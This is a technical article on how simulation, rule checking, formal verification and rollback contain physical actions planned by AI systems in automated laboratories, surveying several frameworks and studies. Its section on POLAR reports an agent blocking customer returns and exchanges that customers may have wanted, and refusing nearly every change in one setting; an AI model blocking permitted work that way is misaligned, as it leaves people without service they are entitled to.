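# Simulation, Verification and Rollback for Physical Actions Planned by AI Systems

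## Why physical actions need a staged procedure

Simulation, verification and rollback are methods for controlling physical actions that an AI system plans and machines carry out. Engineers combine them in a staged procedure. They write down the limits that no action may cross, check the plan against those limits, run it in a simulator, and try it on stand-in equipment or harmless materials. They start the real run only after these checks, and they monitor it with a recovery plan ready in case it stops partway. The stages exist because a wrong action can break an instrument, spoil a sample or injure someone, and nobody can delete the result as they could a wrong paragraph.

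Many of the published cases come from chemistry and biology. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out. The planner is the AI system that proposes the sequence of physical actions. It is often a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Robots that pick up and move objects in other settings raise much the same problems.

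### From a goal to a moving arm

An invented example shows how a plan reaches the hardware. A chemist wants to know whether a new solid dissolves in warm ethanol at 20 mg per millilitre. For this solubility test the planner orders six steps:

1. Put an empty vial in a dosing device, an instrument with a door that weighs out powder.
2. Dose 100 mg of the solid into the vial.
3. Retrieve the vial.
4. Add 5 mL of ethanol.
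5. Fit a vented cap.
6. Heat the vial to 60 °C on a hotplate, with 70 °C as the limit.

The plan is sensible, since its quantities fit the goal (100 mg in 5 mL is 20 mg per millilitre) and its temperature limit is below 78 °C, where ethanol boils at normal pressure. But no machine can execute it yet. Step 1 alone requires at least seven device commands: open the door, move the arm to the rack, close the gripper on a vial, carry the vial into the chamber, open the gripper, withdraw the arm, and close the door. A driver (a small program for one device) translates each command into the format the device accepts. The device's controller then turns it into electric currents for the actuators, which are the motors, pumps, valves and heaters that act on the world. Sensors such as balances, thermocouples and cameras send readings back up the chain.

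*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, breaks the transfer of 10 µL from one vessel to another into individual motions. The pipette moves forward along the x, y and z axes, then back along z, y and x so that the tip rises out of the vessel before it moves sideways. Every motion needs a velocity profile, an acceleration limit and positional bounds. The instruction "transfer 10 µL from A to B" includes none of these details, so someone has to build them into the drivers or teach them to the planner.

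*UniLabOS* (2025) describes a laboratory operating system that implements the whole chain and that its developers ran on real equipment. A language model looks up which containers are on the deck, plans the experiment, selects a tool and fills in its parameters. A scheduler turns the resulting actions into jobs. A host computer in the laboratory checks that the devices are free and sends them the jobs. The devices then broadcast their state, typically 10 to 100 times a second, and the software uses these readings to update a digital twin.

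A digital twin is a software model of particular equipment, kept up to date with the equipment's recorded or measured state. A thermocouple touching the vial gives the twin a measured temperature. But if no sensor monitors the dosing chamber, the twin's entry "vial in chamber" is only what the software recorded after sending its last command, and the gripper may have dropped the vial.

### How much of the chain AI systems already run

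In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston, published an experiment in which the AI planner did not control the hardware directly. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-5 design mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 produced a file describing one plate of 384 small wells. A validation program checked the file for layout, controls, replicates, available reagents and permitted volumes. Designs that passed went to Ginkgo's control software, Catalyst, which ran them on instruments linked by robotic arms and a transport track.

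Over six months the laboratory ran 480 such plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture made protein at $422 per gram, against $698 for the best earlier published result. People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote every Catalyst protocol and prepared and loaded the reagents. They also improved the DNA template and the cell extract midway, which contributed to the gains.

Not every design passed validation, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Two flawed plates out of 480 still got through, about 0.4%, though this counts only the flaws that the team noticed after the run. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed 2 µL volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells ended up above their specified 20 µL. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and every well received only glucose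 and ribose. Each error ruined one plate. A thousandfold error in the amount of a reactive chemical could do far more damage, and the same kind of check would have to catch it.

AutoDNA gives AI models more of the work than Ginkgo did. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, after an earlier version appeared as a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Several AI agents divide up the literature search, choice of reagents, experimental design, code and analysis. According to *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the model also generates, checks and corrects control code that spans several devices, a job Ginkgo's staff kept for themselves. The system presents each instrument to the model as a set of "atomic services", with a description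 in ordinary language and a uniform code interface. "Atomic" here means that the services are small building blocks, not that they are all-or-nothing, as it would in databases.

As a demonstration, the team stored digital data in DNA and recovered it correctly. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, says the full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations. The platform also checks programs, tracks the state of the instruments and schedules their use. According to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), it coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument, while people refill the reagents and consumables and maintain the machines.

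Neither report gives the number of operations that failed or needed repeating, which would be useful because even a low failure rate can make a fault likely over a long run. If each operation failed independently once in 10,000 times, which would be a very good rate, the chance of at least one fault in 11,382 operations would be 1 − 0.9999^11,382, or about 68%. A procedure for a run of that length therefore has to expect a fault partway through and plan for it.

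### Valid commands that do damage

A validation program like Ginkgo's can check that a command is well formed and that its values are within the permitted ranges, but whether the command is safe depends on facts it does not contain. In the six-step example, "move the arm into the dosing chamber" would pass validation even if the chamber door were shut. "Heat to 60 °C" is harmless for a vial with a vented cap but risky for a sealed one, because pressure builds up inside. If the planner swapped steps 5 and 6, all six commands would still be valid, but the laboratory would be heating an open vial of flammable solvent.

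*Safe-SDL* calls this problem the syntax-to-safety gap, meaning that an AI system can write a syntactically valid protocol that is physically unsafe to execute. The causes it lists include wrong reaction conditions, steps in the wrong order and outdated safety knowledge. It also cites benchmark tests in which models often fail to recognise laboratory hazards.

In one case in *Safe-SDL*, a planner orders all the catalyst to be added at once to finish a reaction quickly. The digital twin predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, and the software rejects the command. The command was well-formed, but the reaction would have given off heat too fast. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts this version. *Safe-SDL* presents the case as a documented intervention and connects it with the UniLabOS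 platform, but the UniLabOS paper reports no such event, so the case is probably best read as an illustration.

*Safe-SDL* advises against designing on the assumption that better models will close the gap, and treats the planner's errors as a permanent condition that the surrounding system must contain. A stronger reason, which holds however good models become, is that even a planner that makes no chemistry errors works from a record of the laboratory, and that record can be out of date. If the record shows an open door that has since swung shut, a plan that is correct according to the record will drive the arm into the door. Better models reduce the number of bad plans, but they don't correct a stale record or stop a gripper from slipping.

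### What a database can undo

Database designers solved a similar problem long ago, and laboratory software borrows their solution. When a bank moves $100 from one account to another, its computer subtracts from one balance and then adds to the other. If the computer fails between these two changes, the $100 disappears. Databases prevent this by grouping the changes into a transaction, which they treat as a single unit. A transaction has four properties, known by their initials as ACID. The table compares each property with what happens when the dosing device in the example weighs out 100 mg of powder.

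| Property | In a database | In the dosing step |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Either all the changes take effect or none does | A dose that stops at 40 mg leaves 40 mg in the vial |
| Consistency | A completed transaction leaves data that obey the stated rules, such as an unchanged total across both accounts | Software can check rules about masses and positions, but only on the values it has |
| Isolation | Transactions that run at the same time give the same result as some one-after-another order | A lock keeps other programs away from the device, but not a person's hand or damp air |
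| Durability | Completed changes survive a crash | The powder survives a power cut unaided, while the record of it may not |

Physical actions cannot be atomic. A typical database achieves atomicity by keeping a log that lets it undo unfinished changes after a crash. This works because the database can restore a stored value exactly, such as a balance of $500, and can hide the half-finished state from everyone until the transaction is complete.

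Physical actions can stop partway and cannot always be undone. While the system adds a 100 mg dose of powder to a vial, the process can stop at any mass between 0 and 100 mg. Software can instantly reset the vial's recorded mass to 0 mg, but the powder will still be there. The arm can return to its rest position and the door can open again, but each of these is a new motion that takes time and can itself fail. Physical rollback, the return to an earlier state, therefore covers only some parts of a system.

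### Safe-SDL's transaction for the laboratory

*Safe-SDL* nevertheless models its protocol, CRUTD, on the database transaction. CRUTD puts every physical operation through six phases, with an abort path for failures. The heating step of the example, with invented temperatures, illustrates the protocol.

In the create phase, the planner submits a request that specifies a change, here a hotplate setpoint of 60 °C. The system logs the request together with the reasoning that led to it. In the read phase, the system locks the resources involved, the hotplate and the vial, and takes a snapshot of the relevant sensor readings. It locks them before the simulation because otherwise another program could move the vial while the simulator was running, and the result would no longer match the state of the laboratory.

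In the undergo phase, a digital twin simulates the operation along the entire path from the current state to the target. A hotplate with a 70 °C limit may settle at 60 °C but pass through 73 °C on the way, so checking only the end point would miss the violation. The test phase compares the simulated path with the limits. *Safe-SDL* writes each limit as a function c(x) of the system's state x, and the state is acceptable as long as c(x) ≤ 0. For the hotplate, c is the temperature in °C minus 70, so a simulated peak of 73 °C gives +3 and fails. The test phase also analyzes how the outcome varies when the model's parameters are uncertain, because a predicted peak of 69 °C could still exceed the limit if the prediction is off by five degrees.

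Only a request that passes reaches the do phase, where the system sends the commands to the hardware. The system monitors the sensors during execution and aborts if the observed behaviour departs significantly from the predicted path. The builder decides how large a departure counts as significant. *Safe-SDL* adds control barrier functions, which correct unsafe commands in real time. In the confirm phase, the system checks that the state it reached matches the target within a tolerance, and releases the locks.

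A measurement can confirm that a step succeeded only if it can distinguish success from failure. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced the intended compound along with an unwanted one of the same mass-to-charge ratio. Mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by that ratio, could not tell the two apart. The automated system therefore treated the step as a success and continued, ending with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which distinguishes molecules by their structure.

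*Safe-SDL* gives the least detail on the abort path. A failure in validation or execution moves the operation to an aborted state with "appropriate rollback and comprehensive logging". This is enough for a request that fails the test phase, because nothing physical has happened and the system can drop the request. A failure during execution is harder to handle. If the vial has reached 68 °C and is still warming when the monitor aborts, switching off the hotplate does not remove the heat already in it. The system must also decide whether the arm should lift the vial off or whether moving hot solvent is the greater risk, and whether another program may use the hotplate straight away. *Safe-SDL* releases the locks at confirmation and gives no rule for an abort.

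If dosing stops with 40 mg in the vial instead of 100 mg, the laboratory could resume dosing, discard the vial, or add 2 mL of ethanol instead of 5 mL and still test 20 mg per millilitre. Adding less ethanol would be a compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the original state. Database designers use the same idea for long-running work, in what they call sagas. The term "appropriate rollback" does not specify which option to choose. Elsewhere, *Safe-SDL* relies on the planner to have a recovery strategy for each kind of failure, which leaves the hardest decision to the component that the framework was built to contain.

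*Safe-SDL* also reports no hardware test of the sequence. It describes itself as version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to future versions. It cites other people's systems as support, mainly UniLabOS, which it says already uses CRUTD.

### The other CRUTD

In *UniLabOS*, CRUTD instead stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete. Four of these are the standard operations on database records, and the developers added transfer for moving material. A workflow may use these operations in many orders, whereas Safe-SDL's CRUTD is a sequence of stages that a single operation passes through. Results from one version are therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

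The two designs overlap. Before a transfer, UniLabOS checks the plan against the physical connections, resource constraints and locks. It can also run the commands in a simulator that checks for collisions, unreachable positions and broken protocol rules. For liquid handling, it also tracks volumes. The developers conclude that execution stays within safe bounds even when an agent's plan is flawed. That seems too strong, since none of these checks would predict a runaway reaction.

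The developers demonstrated UniLabOS on hardware in four settings. One was a liquid-handling workstation. In another, a synthesis station made 5.3 g of a product through a two-step reaction. In the third, a battery laboratory spread over three workstations, the developers disconnected one host computer; the scheduler paused the work that depended on it, let the other queue continue, and reconciled the records after reconnection. In the fourth, an electrolysis system automatically switched to a gentler operating mode when the dissolved solids in its water surged to 1,965 parts per million. These are useful demonstrations of coordination, but they do not measure how many dangerous plans the checks stop. The developers leave automated recovery from physical exceptions to future work.

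UniLabOS describes its transfer operation as atomic, but this is true only of the software's record, not of the liquid. The software records the liquid in its new container only after the devices confirm the action and any available sensors confirm the result. If the confirmation fails, the software rolls the record back and issues an error. Suppose the pump in step 4 of the example stalls after 3 mL of ethanol. The restored record shows no ethanol in the vial. A planner that reads this record and ignores the error will order the full 5 mL again, and the vial will hold 8 mL.

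## Writing down the limits and marking the steps that cannot be undone

A program can check a plan only against limits written in a form it can evaluate. An instruction such as "heat the vial carefully" has to be replaced by a measurable limit, such as "the liquid stays at or below 70 °C", and a sensor has to measure the liquid's temperature. People who know the chemistry and the equipment therefore begin by writing the rules that every plan must obey and noting, for each step, whether the laboratory could undo it.

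### Turning hazards into rules

The writers start with what could go wrong. In the solubility test, the arm could hit a closed door, the ethanol could boil over, a sealed vial could burst, and a wrong dose could ruin the result. A few kinds of rules cover most of these hazards. A numeric limit bounds a quantity for the whole run. A precondition must be true before an action may start, and a postcondition should be true after it ends. An ordering rule restricts the sequence of actions. Operating conditions describe the circumstances for which the writers designed the other rules, and there are no guarantees outside those circumstances.

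The table gives one rule of each form for the test, with invented numbers. The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must also be true.

| Form | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | The liquid never gets hotter than 70 °C | always (T_liquid ≤ 70) |
| Precondition | The arm enters the dosing chamber only if the door is open | start(enter_chamber) → door = open |
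| Postcondition | When dosing ends, the vial holds 98 to 102 mg of solid | end(dose) → 98 ≤ m_solid ≤ 102 |
| Ordering rule | Heating does not start until the arm has fitted the vented cap | (not heat) until fit_vented_cap |
| Operating conditions | The run uses an approved solid, a room at 18 to 26 °C and air pressure of at least 90 kPa | always (solid ∈ Approved and 18 ≤ T_room ≤ 26 and p_air ≥ 90) |

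Small differences in a rule's logic change which cases it covers. The precondition applies only when the arm starts to move, so a door that swings shut two seconds later breaks no rule. Covering that case as well requires "always (arm_in_chamber → door = open)". The ordering rule has a similar gap, because a plan that fits the cap, takes it off again and then heats the vial still obeys it. The rule "always (heating → cap = vented)" closes this gap because it refers to the state of the vial, not the history of the plan.

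The operating conditions define a set of states, and each added condition makes the set smaller. Leaving the set is not itself an accident, but the other rules may no longer prevent one. The 70 °C limit keeps the ethanol from boiling at normal air pressure, but in a laboratory 3,000 m above sea level, ethanol boils at about 69 °C. The ethanol could boil there without breaking the temperature rule, and only the condition on air pressure would stop the run.

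### How a rule set goes wrong

A hazard missing from the rules is the hardest fault to find. Suppose the new solid decomposes at 55 °C and gives off heat. None of the first four rules covers decomposition, so a plan can satisfy them all until the temperature starts to run away. The list of approved solids helps only if somebody tested the solid for decomposition before adding it. Chemical engineers look for such gaps with a hazard and operability study, asking at each step what would happen with more of something, less of it, none of it, or the reverse. The method is slow and depends on who takes part, but software that checks plans against rules cannot find a hazard that the rules leave out.

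Some rules contain a term that no installed sensor measures. T_liquid is the temperature of the liquid, but many hotplates measure only the plate. If the solid gives off heat, the liquid can be hotter than the plate, and a guard that uses the plate temperature will not detect the difference. A probe in the vial solves this if the guard allows for the probe's error. If the probe is accurate to 2 °C, the guard has to act at a reading of 68 °C to keep the true temperature at or below 70 °C. "Vented" is harder to check, since a camera can recognise the cap but probably not a blocked vent. The rule writers can add a sensor, choose a related quantity that the laboratory already measures, or give the check to a person. They also need a default for missing readings, and the cautious one is to treat an unknown value as a violation.

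Two sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule keeps the arm away from the hotplate while its surface is above 50 °C, to protect the gripper. Another requires the arm to remove the vial if the liquid exceeds 70 °C. When the liquid reaches 71 °C, the arm breaks a rule whether it moves or stays. No normal run reaches this state, so months of successful operation would not expose the conflict. A program can search the model for states in which the rules permit no action. Here the people writing the rules could rank them, or avoid the choice by installing a hotplate that drops away from the vial.

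### Translating written rules with LabGuard

Most laboratories already have safety rules, but they are written for people, in manuals and hazard statements. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate these rules into guards, small programs that check a robot's actions before they happen.

The model translates each rule into six fields. For example, one rule is that hydrochloric acid must not mix with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the two release chlorine gas. The constraint type is chemical incompatibility, and the substances are the acid and the hypochlorite. The action scope lists the actions that activate the guard, here pouring, transferring and mixing. The predicate is the condition that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. The severity is high, and the intervention is to block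 the action.

A compiler then selects a ready-made check for the constraint type and fills in the substances and any thresholds. It rejects translations that have missing fields or name unknown substances. During the run, the guard compares each proposed action with the current contents, volume and temperature of every container, along with the rest of the current state. It then passes, modifies or blocks the action. Because these checks don't use the language model, a translation error stays the same from run to run, and a chemist can find it by reading the six fields.

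For training and testing, the team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, the chemical database PubChem, reference works and experts, and paraphrased them into 812 examples. On sources left out of training, the best version scored 79.4 out of 100 for action scope, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false inclusions. It did much worse on predicates, matching the annotators' version exactly only 23% of the time. The guards often activated at the right moment but with a different condition from the one the annotators had written.

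Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% of simulated episodes, using translations by the language model before its training, to 23.8% with the full system. Guards were running in both cases, so the drop measures the benefit of better translation, not of adding guards. Simple pattern matching, with no language model, gave a rate of 34.2%.

A replay of 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, shows more about the guards. The trained system caught 41 of the 70, compared with 7 when there were no guards. Guards compiled from the human annotators' labels caught 54, with four false alarms. The other 16 needed checks that LabGuard does not have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. So 16 of the trained system's 29 misses were hazards that LabGuard has no checks for. The other 13 were translation failures, which are the only misses a better language model could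 remove.

The team also connected the guards to a learned robot controller in a simulated laboratory called LabUtopia. The guards changed fewer than 0.5% of the controller's actions, and its success rate did not fall on any task. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. But a fixed filter on joint positions and speeds, which does not depend on the translated safety rules, alone reduced violations to 0.9, so most of the improvement may have little to do with those rules.

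All of these tests ran in simulation, and Yang and colleagues make no claim about real laboratories. The difference matters for these guards because a simulator holds the exact contents of every container, whereas a real laboratory has to infer most of them from its records. If a pump stalls and the record wrongly shows an empty vial, as in the earlier UniLabOS example, a guard that reads the record will pass a transfer it should block.

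### What it means to undo an action

Rules of this kind keep a plan within its limits, but they don't show what the laboratory could recover if the plan stopped halfway. Planning theory, the branch of AI that studies how programs find sequences of actions, defines this precisely. It describes the world as a list of variables with values, such as "door = closed". An action has preconditions and effects. For example, opening the door requires "door = closed" and changes it to "door = open".

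Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) study how a program can decide whether an action is reversible, meaning that some sequence of available actions restores the state from which it was taken. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues write this condition as π[a[s]] = s, which means that applying action a in state s and then the sequence π leads back to s. Such a π must exist for every state under consideration in which the action can start, so whether an action is reversible can depend on which states are considered. For example, fitting a cap is reversible if the arm has its uncapping tool in all of those states, but not if the tool is missing in some of them.

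An action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it whatever the state was beforehand. Fitting the cap is uniformly reversible, because unscrewing it always undoes it. Setting the hotplate to 60 °C is not, because undoing it means restoring the earlier setpoint, which could have been 25 °C or 40 °C, and the two cases look the same after the action.

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues) derives a quick test from this problem. If an action changes a variable that its precondition does not fix, no single reversal is guaranteed to work from every state. An engineer can easily fix this for the hotplate by recording the old setpoint before changing it, or by tightening the precondition so that the action may start only from 25 °C.

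Real actions can also have more than one outcome. In an example from Med and colleagues, someone opens a window to air a room. The person can usually close it again, but it may break while closing, and the model has no action that repairs glass. They call an action weakly reversible if there is a chance of getting back from every outcome, and strongly reversible if getting back is guaranteed. They then add a safe way to close the window once the door is shut and the draught has stopped, which makes opening the window strongly reversible if the door and window both started closed. Similarly, in a laboratory, lifting a vial out of the dosing device is only a weak reversal if the gripper might drop it. A padded tray under the gripper's path could keep a dropped vial from breaking, so that the arm can pick it up again.

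The guarantee in strong reversibility assumes that repeating an action will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes. This assumption holds for a gripper that occasionally slips, but not for one with a burnt-out motor. Even when it holds, the guarantee does not limit the number of attempts. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore give each action a cost and ask how much a reversal could cost in the worst case.

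Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping program. Adding an item to the cart can be undone at a cost of 1, by removing it. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs 12 if all goes well, since the return costs 10 and the program must then find the item and add it to the cart again. But the item may become unavailable at each attempt, so the worst-case cost has no limit. They suggest that a program ask for human approval when an action has no acceptable worst-case cost. A low best-case cost is not enough, because the low-cost way to undo the action may fail.

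Their automatic tests also left many actions undecided. Of 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, 383 had a finite worst-case cost of reversal. For another 506, the tests found a guaranteed reversal, but one with no limit on its cost. The tests certified 158 as irreversible and could not classify 813, or 43%. Laboratory models may give different proportions, but a builder who uses such tests still needs a rule for the undecided actions. It seems safest to treat them as irreversible until someone shows otherwise.

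### A cooled sample may not be the same sample

All these verdicts apply to a model, which contains only the variables that somebody chose. If the only variable for the vial is its temperature, heating it from 25 °C to 60 °C is reversible, because the vial can cool back to 25 °C. If the model also includes whether the compound is intact, and the compound decomposes at 55 °C, the same step is irreversible.

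Smaller changes can matter too. A vented cap lets vapour out, and if 0.25 mL of the ethanol evaporates, the cooled vial holds 100 mg in 4.75 mL, or about 21 mg per millilitre instead of 20. The solid may also dissolve and recrystallise in a different form, which can change the solubility that the chemist wants to measure.

For a given set of available actions, leaving variables out of a model can make an irreversible step look reversible, but it cannot make a reversible step look irreversible. This is because a sequence that restores every variable in a detailed model also restores the smaller set of variables in a simpler one. A chemist should therefore ask what the model leaves out before relying on a "reversible" verdict.

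### Sorting the six steps

Two classes, reversible and irreversible, are too few for practical use. Dosing is strictly irreversible because returning powder to its stock bottle risks contamination, but the laboratory can compensate for a wrong dose, as it could for the 40 mg dose described earlier. The table therefore puts compensable steps in a separate class and keeps "irreversible" for steps with no adequate compensation.

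| Step | Class | Way back or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the vial in the dosing device | Reversible | Lift it out |
| 2. Dose 100 mg of solid | Compensable | Top up a short dose, or add more ethanol for a long one |
| 3. Retrieve the vial | Reversible | Put it back |
| 4. Add 5 mL of ethanol | Compensable if too little, otherwise usually not | Top up, or discard the vial and start again |
| 5. Fit the vented cap | Reversible | Unscrew it |
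| 6. Heat to 60 °C | Irreversible for an untested solid | None |

The entries assume that the arm does not drop the vial and that its tools work. They also depend on the kind of error. If the dose in step 2 is 110 mg, using 5.5 mL of ethanol keeps the concentration at 20 mg per millilitre. But if the pump delivers 6 mL in step 4, the vial needs another 20 mg of solid, which would mean putting an open vial of flammable liquid into a device for dry powder. Most laboratories would forbid that, so the remaining option is to throw the vial away. A chemist with 2 g of the solid would lose 5% of it, but a chemist with only 100 mg would lose all of it, just as if it had decomposed.

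Step 6 could move to a milder class if earlier tests show that the solid survives 60 °C and keeps its crystal form. The main loss would then be evaporated ethanol, which the laboratory can measure by weighing the vial before and after heating, and then replace. The class therefore applies to a step performed with a particular material on particular equipment, and the laboratory has to review it when either changes.

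### Why irreversible steps come late

Suppose a plan has one irreversible step and five others, each of which fails once in 100 runs. If the irreversible step comes first, a later failure can waste the sample in about 4.9% of runs (1 − 0.99^5). If it comes last, the same failures occur while the laboratory can still go back or make a repair.

Chemistry often fixes the order, however. In the solubility test, the ethanol has to go in before the heating starts. But the laboratory can still warm the empty hotplate to 60 °C and confirm that a vented cap is in the rack before it doses any solid. If the heater is broken, the laboratory then loses a few minutes but no material. It can also make the irreversible step smaller by first heating 10 mg of solid in 0.5 mL of ethanol, which has the same concentration, so that 90 mg remain if the solid decomposes.

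Some samples are exceptions because they degrade in air or react while they stand, so a long series of checks can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. For these, the checks should happen before anyone opens the sample.

The checks should match the class of the step. Before step 1, a reading that shows the door open may be enough, because a misplaced vial is easy to move. Before step 6, the system should take fresh readings of the cap and the temperature instead of relying on its records, and it should stop the run if a reading is missing. These stricter checks will cause more false alarms, and each one delays the run, but they are usually worthwhile because a missed fault at step 6 would ruin the sample or possibly the hotplate.

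### Looking for the way back before acting

A person can sort six steps by hand, but an AI system that chooses new actions all day needs a way to sort them automatically. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built one for AI agents that use software tools. They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, so the actions were bookings and refunds, not movements of powder.

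Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the change. It relies on a hand-written list of relations between tools, in five tiers. An exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on how confident the person who wrote the entry is in it. An inverse that works only under some condition is scored the same way if the condition holds at that moment, and otherwise scores 0. A compensation loses part of its score for what it fails to recover. The last two tiers, actions that use up something irreplaceable and actions with effects outside the system, such as sending an email, score 0.

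POLAR scores a recovery sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. A compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 20%, it scores 0.76 and POLAR blocks the action. Scoring by the weakest step catches a single irreversible action in a long sequence, but it can miss small losses that add up. Five compensations that each lose 10% would all score 0.9 at full confidence, so the sequence would pass, although only 59% would remain if the losses compounded. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

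Kang and colleagues tried six language models in the three settings, and POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, most models did worse, one of them by 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there that the customers may have wanted.

It is also unclear whether the recovery sequences caused the gains. In one comparison on the airline tasks, POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline's list contains none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when it could use all the recovery relations. Refusing to act may have helped as much as searching for recovery sequences. The task score does not measure prevented harm, and POLAR neither simulates nor carries out the recovery sequences it finds.

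The shop's problem would be worse in a laboratory that copied the design. Heating an untested solid scores 0, so a gate at 0.80 would block the step the chemist set up the experiment to perform. It would make more sense for a low score to trigger stricter checks or a request for approval. POLAR has a mode that asks the user for consent instead of blocking, but Kang and colleagues withhold its comparative results because their archived records conflict.

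## Checking the plan by formal verification

Once people have written the limits in logic, a program can check a plan against them before anything moves. Formal verification, the strictest way to do this, proves mathematically that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property. The model is a simplified description of the laboratory, so the proof applies to the real laboratory only as far as the model is accurate.

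Stepping a plan through a model proves only that the plan breaks no rules if carried out exactly as written. Model checking examines every state the model can reach, so it covers every plan the model allows. Deductive proof shows that a program gives the right output for every possible input, but it is practical mainly for small programs, such as one that stops a robot.

### A well-formed plan that cools the wrong flask

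Some earlier systems checked little more than grammar. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) describes CLAIRify, which uses the language model GPT-3 to translate written chemistry procedures into XDL, a structured language for laboratory robots. An ordinary program, the verifier, checks that the file is readable, that each action exists and has its required properties, and that every vessel and reagent is on a list. It sends any errors back to GPT-3 with the faulty plan, for up to ten rounds.

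CLAIRify produced valid plans for 105 of 108 published organic syntheses, compared with 92 for an older rule-based translator. In a small trial of different feedback messages, all ten procedures succeeded when the message contained the plan and a list of its errors, but none succeeded when it indicated only that the plan was wrong.

The verifier does not keep track of what is in each vessel, however, and Skreta and colleagues report plans that reuse a vessel without washing it. A plan they print to show CLAIRify's advantage over the older translator contains a worse error, although every line of it is valid XDL. In the original procedure, the chemist cools a solution of m-CPBA, a strong oxidiser, to 0 °C and then adds another solution drop by drop. CLAIRify's plan puts the m-CPBA in one vessel and cools a second, still empty vessel. It then fills the second vessel and transfers the contents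 to the first, with no instruction to go slowly. Chemists usually cool a mixture and add to it slowly to control the heat of the reaction, so the plan drops both precautions.

### Stepping one plan through a model

A checker has to track the state of the equipment to detect an empty vessel or a closed door. A symbolic model tracks it using the variables, preconditions and effects of planning theory. The checker starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies the action's effects to the variables, and moves to the next action.

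Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. In this notation, the rule about the dosing device's door is:

G (arm_inside → door_open)

G stands for "globally" and means the same as "always" in the earlier rules. The whole formula therefore means that the dosing device's door is open whenever the arm is inside the device.

In the solubility test the door has to open twice, once to let the vial in and once to let it out, because it closes for the weighing. Suppose the planner forgets the second opening. The checker then produces this trace:

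| Command | Door afterwards | Arm afterwards | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the door | Open | Outside | Holds |
| 2. Move the arm to the rack | Open | Outside | Holds |
| 3. Close the gripper on a vial | Open | Outside | Holds |
| 4. Carry the vial into the chamber | Open | Inside | Holds |
| 5. Open the gripper | Open | Inside | Holds |
| 6. Withdraw the arm | Open | Outside | Holds |
| 7. Close the door | Closed | Outside | Holds |
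| 8. Dose 100 mg of solid | Closed | Outside | Holds |
| 9. Move the arm into the chamber | Closed | Inside | Broken |

A trace that ends in a violation, called a counterexample, shows the planner what to repair. In this case, the planner can insert "open the door" before command 9. A cruder check that only looked for an "open the door" command somewhere before the arm enters would pass this plan because of command 1.

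### SAGE's gate and its repairs

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, September 2026) describes a check of this kind for simulated household robots. The check is a gate of about 250 lines of Python that tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. Each action has a fixed rule. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found an object and have an empty gripper. The gate uses no language model and takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan, so a robot can run it before every action. When a rule fails, the gate returns the reason, such as "no find before pick".

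SAGE also splits each task into two to five sub-goals, so that when a step fails, the language model rewrites only the rest of that sub-goal. Bui and colleagues tested this by causing one failure in the middle of each task. Every method they tried recovered every time, but SAGE averaged 1.18 calls to the language model, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan.

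Two details of SAGE's repair process would matter in a laboratory. After a failure, SAGE works out the current state by replaying the completed actions through its model instead of taking new readings. If the gripper dropped a vial unnoticed two steps earlier, the replayed state will still show the vial in the gripper. Also, the published algorithm sends a repair that fails its check back to the language model once, then returns the new version unchecked. The gate can still block a bad action just before the robot performs it, but the robot may already have performed the steps before it. A laboratory version should check the whole remaining plan again, including the later sub-goals, because the repair may have changed the state from which they start.

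Across four language models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. To test whether this helped, Bui and colleagues measured the share of steps that the simulator accepted, which the gate has no access to. The share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no checks of its own. For three planners that already structured their work, including SAGE itself, the gains of 1.6 to 8.1 points were not statistically significant. The 206 blocks are not a count of prevented accidents, because some of the blocked actions, such as picking up an object before locating it, might simply have failed.

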